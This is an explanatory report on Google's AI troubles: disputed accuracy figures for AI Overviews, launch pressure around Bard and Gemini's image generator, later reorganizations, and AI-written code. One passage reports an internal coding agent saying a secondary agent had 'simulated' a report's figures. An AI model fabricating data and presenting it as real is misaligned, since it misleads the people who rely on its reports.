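A Google spokesperson told Ortiz (2026) for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the study had "serious holes." The company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions do not resemble what people search for.

Errors in the benchmark's answer key can cause a correct overview to be marked wrong, but they do not seem large enough to change the overall result. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter as many questions, and according to Webb, Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 points. This is only indirect evidence, because the comparison covers the models and not the overviews.

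The objection to AI grading is weaker for correctness, because GPT-5 only had to compare an overview with a known answer. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is harder. Oumi's staff checked samples by hand, and on 25 accurate overviews they found that HallOumi had no false positives and missed about 3%. The result is reassuring, but the sample is small and Oumi sells tools for building models of this kind. Xu and colleagues also used an AI judge, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98 of 100 claims.

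Google's strongest objection is that the test questions were unrepresentative. OpenAI kept only questions that had caused at least one of its older models, GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, to hallucinate, so the set is harder than a random sample of factual questions. But the test was lenient in another way, because Oumi's accuracy score ignores mistakes in the overview outside the answer to the question. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside tests were still crucial. He also defended testing through the ordinary search page, since Google offers researchers no better way to run such tests.

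### The figure of 57 million errors an hour

The most quoted number from the episode, the hourly count of wrong answers, is an estimate. The Times put it at tens of millions, and TechSpot at more than 57 million. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If 10% of them produce a wrong answer, that is 57 million wrong answers an hour. At the 9% error rate that Oumi found for Gemini 3, it would be 51 million.

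The calculation needs another term:

*wrong overviews per hour = searches per hour × share of searches that show an overview × share of those overviews that are wrong*

TechSpot's figure rests on the unstated assumption that every search shows an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that 50% of searches show one and that the error rate is 9%, which comes to about 616 million wrong answers a day, or 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues measured the share by running 55,393 trending searches and got an overview on 13.7% of them.

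| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong, if 10% are wrong | Wrong, if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 57 million | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 285 million | 29 million | 2.9 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7.8 million | 0.8 million |

The 13.7% also doesn't represent all Google searches, because the searches all came from one location in the United States and about half were about sports. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the rest, so the overall share depends heavily on how people phrase their searches.

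The error rate is even less certain. Applying Oumi's 9% or 10% to every overview assumes that people's searches are about as hard as SimpleQA questions, which nobody has shown. The 1% column is only an illustration, but even with that rate and the lowest share in the table, Google would show about 800,000 wrong overviews an hour.

Google could narrow the range by having people grade a random sample of real overviews and publishing the results. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not released comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Google warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that the feature "can and will make mistakes" but does not state how often.

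## What insiders and executives said about the causes

Google explained the false pictures and search answers as software problems, but did not explain why it had released the software in that state. Evidence about the reasons comes from staff, leaked documents and a few unusually frank executives.

### Langley's sources and a leaked email

Langley's reporting from inside Google draws on very different kinds of source. He and O'Reilly quoted an unnamed senior employee in their February 2024 article on how Google had become an ordinary place to work. His April 2026 report on AI-written code, listed under his byline in Ben's Bites' *Google says 75% of new code*, relies on a figure from the company. An unnamed employee can describe anger that Google would never publicize, but readers cannot tell how much that person knew or whether they were acting on a grudge. Google has the actual data but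 chooses which parts to release.

In February 2023, Business Insider reviewed an email in which Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours that week testing Bard. Thousands of people inside and outside the company were already rating its answers for quality, safety and "groundedness." A week before the email, Bard had given a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in a demonstration.

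The story changed as other outlets repeated it. TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* described the request as two to four hours a day, which would have taken up to half of everyone's working week. Many readers also learned of several of the insider reports below through summaries, so it is important to distinguish the original wording from that of the summaries.

### The pressure to launch quickly

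The strongest evidence that Google hurried concerns Bard. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents for an April 2023 article, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The workers said Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT came out, and became more willing to take risks.

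That month Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Google scores products on several measures before release. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness," Google's term for reducing bias.

One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar," and another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February 2023 that asked Google not to launch Bard. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, had also said Google hesitated to put Bard in a product because it was not "really ready," according to Business Insider.

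People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards as an "experiment." Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards.

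WIRED returned to the subject in March 2025 with *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI*, for which it interviewed more than 50 current and former Google employees, according to Quartz. One was Hsiao, by then vice president and general manager of the Gemini app and Speech, who spoke under her own name. She said Google gave her team 100 days to build a ChatGPT rival and asked for "quality over speed, but fast."

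Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarizes WIRED's reporting on the safety review. Google's responsible innovation team would normally have taken months to do the review, but the company pushed it to finish sooner. Reviewers worked evenings and weekends and still could not keep up with new models and features. WIRED reported that Google overruled warnings that would have delayed Bard.

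Google denied part of this, telling WIRED that no team with "a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against one. But two employees had told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, and Gennai said that senior leaders made the final decision. If the reviewers could only advise, they could have objected to the launch without making Google's statement false. This is an inference, since Google did not name the teams it meant, but it fits both accounts better than assuming that one side lied.

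There is less public evidence about the image generator. The Verge reported in March 2024 that insiders said the bad responses got through testing because Google was in a hurry to ship. Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess* adds that Google used an older image model to launch the feature sooner. Benzinga produced its summary partly with AI, so its wording may not reflect exactly what the insiders said. Raghavan's apology did not say that the company chose Imagen 2 to save time. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, one anonymous person also blamed "shortcuts" after the code red.

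Bloomberg's sources described both the hurry and the bureaucratic, risk-averse company that Langley and O'Reilly had portrayed. One former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers could struggle to get access to its most advanced models at all. Google had been slow to release anything, and then had to do it in months. This helps explain why obvious faults survived until launch, although haste alone cannot explain why the pictures erred in one particular direction.

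### Testing and what Google did with the results

In a video filmed at AGI House in San Francisco, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation," and he thought the problem was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). Google did not immediately respond to the article. Benzinga later wrote that Brin had admitted to rushing the feature, but the words quoted are only about testing.

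Speaking informally, Brin said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases," but that this was unintentional. He said rival text models would also produce strange answers if tested deeply, and that Gemini was already at least 80% better on "the test cases that we've covered." That figure is only partly reassuring because it excludes whatever Google had not thought to test, and such gaps in testing were the original problem if Brin's diagnosis is right.

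About 80,000 people helped test Bard, according to Android Authority. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that Google had also announced in July 2023, seven months before the image failure, a team dedicated to finding faults in its AI products.

WIRED's account suggests that some of the testing caught problems with the image generator before its release. Employees who tried a version without its safeguards found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged the product team to block all images of people, but Google released a version that could generate them.

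Android Authority suggests that Google then overcorrected in response to this feedback. If so, the testers had exposed the model's original bias, and Google needed to test the correction as thoroughly as it had tested the original model. A tester looking for racist stereotypes could easily pass a system that drew a Black German soldier in 1943, which supports Mitchell's guess about what the team had prepared for. But if the team had also heard the warnings that Solana's sources described, "not thorough testing" understates the failure.

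WIRED reported that an engineer questioned whether Google Pixel users needed AI-written weather reports when existing graphics gave the same information. A senior director ordered a test, and 90% of the people who responded gave the reports a thumbs-up. Such ratings are a sensible way to find out whether people like a feature but a poor check on accuracy, since people can enjoy a summary without noticing that it is wrong.

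### The split between models and products

Insiders cited by The Verge also described a poor fit between two parts of Google, according to Benzinga. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, ran the organization that built the models, and Raghavan, then a senior vice president, ran the one that put them into products.

Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* reported that the Gemini chatbot was part of Knowledge & Information, Raghavan's division, until October 2024. DeepMind built Imagen 2. It is harder to show that this split caused the false pictures, because the mistake probably came from software that rewrote users' requests before Imagen 2 received them. Benzinga's summary does not say who wrote or approved that software, or whether either side thought the other had checked it.

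In April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind, closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had already joined the central Trust and Safety group. He said the moves would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level," which implies that they had not been clear enough before.

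Six months later, in *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) announced that Hsiao's Gemini app team would join DeepMind under Hassabis. Raghavan became Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox took over his division. Pichai did not mention the images when he explained that he expected the app team's move to improve feedback between the teams and get new models into the app faster.

Reorganizations are weak evidence of what went wrong, because companies reorganize for many reasons. Combining research and product work had also caused problems. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* relayed a June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek report in which about two dozen employees described growing pains at the merged laboratory.

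In August 2026, Google told staff that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into its corporate structure, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Hassabis had handed daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu that month and become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Because Google has since moved some teams the other way, the 2024 moves do not prove that the old structure was at fault. The split may have contributed to the image failure, but the case for haste as a cause is much stronger.

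### Pichai's memo and what followed

Pichai wrote to staff about Gemini on the evening of February 27, 2024. Albergotti (2024) first reported the memo and printed it in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Google confirmed that the memo was genuine, and NPR reviewed it for a story carried by Michigan Public (2024).

In his memo, Pichai wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and that "we got it wrong." He did not blame any person or team, and he gave no cause. He promised to review what had happened and listed five kinds of action. Some of the coverage was more dramatic than the memo. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, wrote that Pichai had in effect accused the company of openly favoring ethnic minorities.

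| Promised in February 2024 | What Pichai's later notes report | How far this confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes | Responsible AI teams moved by April 2024; the Gemini app team moved in October | Google announced specific moves, though not as a remedy for the images |
| Updated product guidelines | Nothing | Unconfirmed |
| Improved launch processes | In April, Google was standardizing launch requirements for AI features | Under way, with no details of the requirements |
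| Robust evaluations and red-teaming | In April, Google was increasing its investment in both | Under way, with no amounts or results |
| Technical recommendations | Nothing specific | Unconfirmed |

Neither later note gives the review's findings. Both describe speed as a goal of Google's reorganization, even though haste may have been a main cause of the failures. The April note presents its changes as a way to improve "velocity and execution," and the October note refers to increasing the pace of progress.

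AI Overviews were an early test of the new processes. Google released them to all US users 11 weeks after the memo. Reid said the company had red-teamed them, but the glue and rocks answers still reached the public. The improvements may not have been ready by May, or may not have covered this kind of mistake.

In the April note, Pichai also told employees that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics," though he said he wanted to preserve open discussion. A year earlier, some of Bloomberg's sources had complained that Google was already restricting the internal channels where people voiced doubts, and Google needed staff to speak up to catch faults before launch.

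### AI-written code and the jokes about it

By 2026, executives and staff described Google's own use of AI very differently. Langley reported in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers then reviewed it. Fortune (2024) reported that Pichai had put the share at more than a quarter on an October 2024 earnings call. MobileSyrup's *AI is generating most of Google's code* quoted Pichai's April post, in which he said that agents and engineers had finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

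In June, 404 Media described jokes about these tools on Memegen, an internal Google message board. One was a screenshot from Jetski, Google's internal coding tool. An employee had asked where the figures in a report came from, and the answer was that a secondary agent had "simulated" them. The post, captioned "Thanks Jetski, very useful report," got more than 400 upvotes. Another showed a programmer happily producing huge changes with AI while the people who had to review them despaired.

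The official figure is good evidence that Google's programmers use AI heavily, but much weaker evidence that they get more done. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines of code a week. If they now write 25 and AI writes 75, the AI share is 75%, and they produce as much code as before with less typing. The share is also 75% if they still write 100 lines and AI adds 300, which somebody then has to review. In that case they produce four times as much code, though it may not be good.

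The memes can show that a particular failure happened and that some employees were fed up, but not how often the tools fail, because employees don't make memes about code that worked. 404 Media's reporter had seen dozens, and one employee estimated that staff had shared hundreds or thousands in a year. The site redrew the images to protect its sources, so readers cannot inspect the originals. Even 400 upvotes is a small number at a company that had roughly 80,000 people test Bard.

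The two reports are compatible. An unnamed employee told 404 Media that AI had removed the bottleneck in writing code and created new ones in testing, building and human review. That complaint makes most sense if AI does write a large share of the code. The same person said staff felt pressure to exaggerate how long a project would have taken without AI. This is one person's account, but it is a good reason to be careful with comparisons like Pichai's sixfold speedup, which depend on such estimates.

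Other reports also suggest dissatisfaction. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* cited a Business Insider report that some DeepMind employees could use Claude Code, Anthropic's competing tool. In July, a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that Google had neglected coding agents while racing to defend Search from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Google disputed that low morale was holding back its models.

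A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to criticize its internal tools and that it was "critical that we maintain humans in the loop." After the story came out, Google asked the site to publish a version of the statement without the line about humans in the loop, according to an update quoted by Willison (2026). The request was strange because Google's own description of the 75% figure includes human review, but it does not show that Google has stopped reviewing AI-written code.
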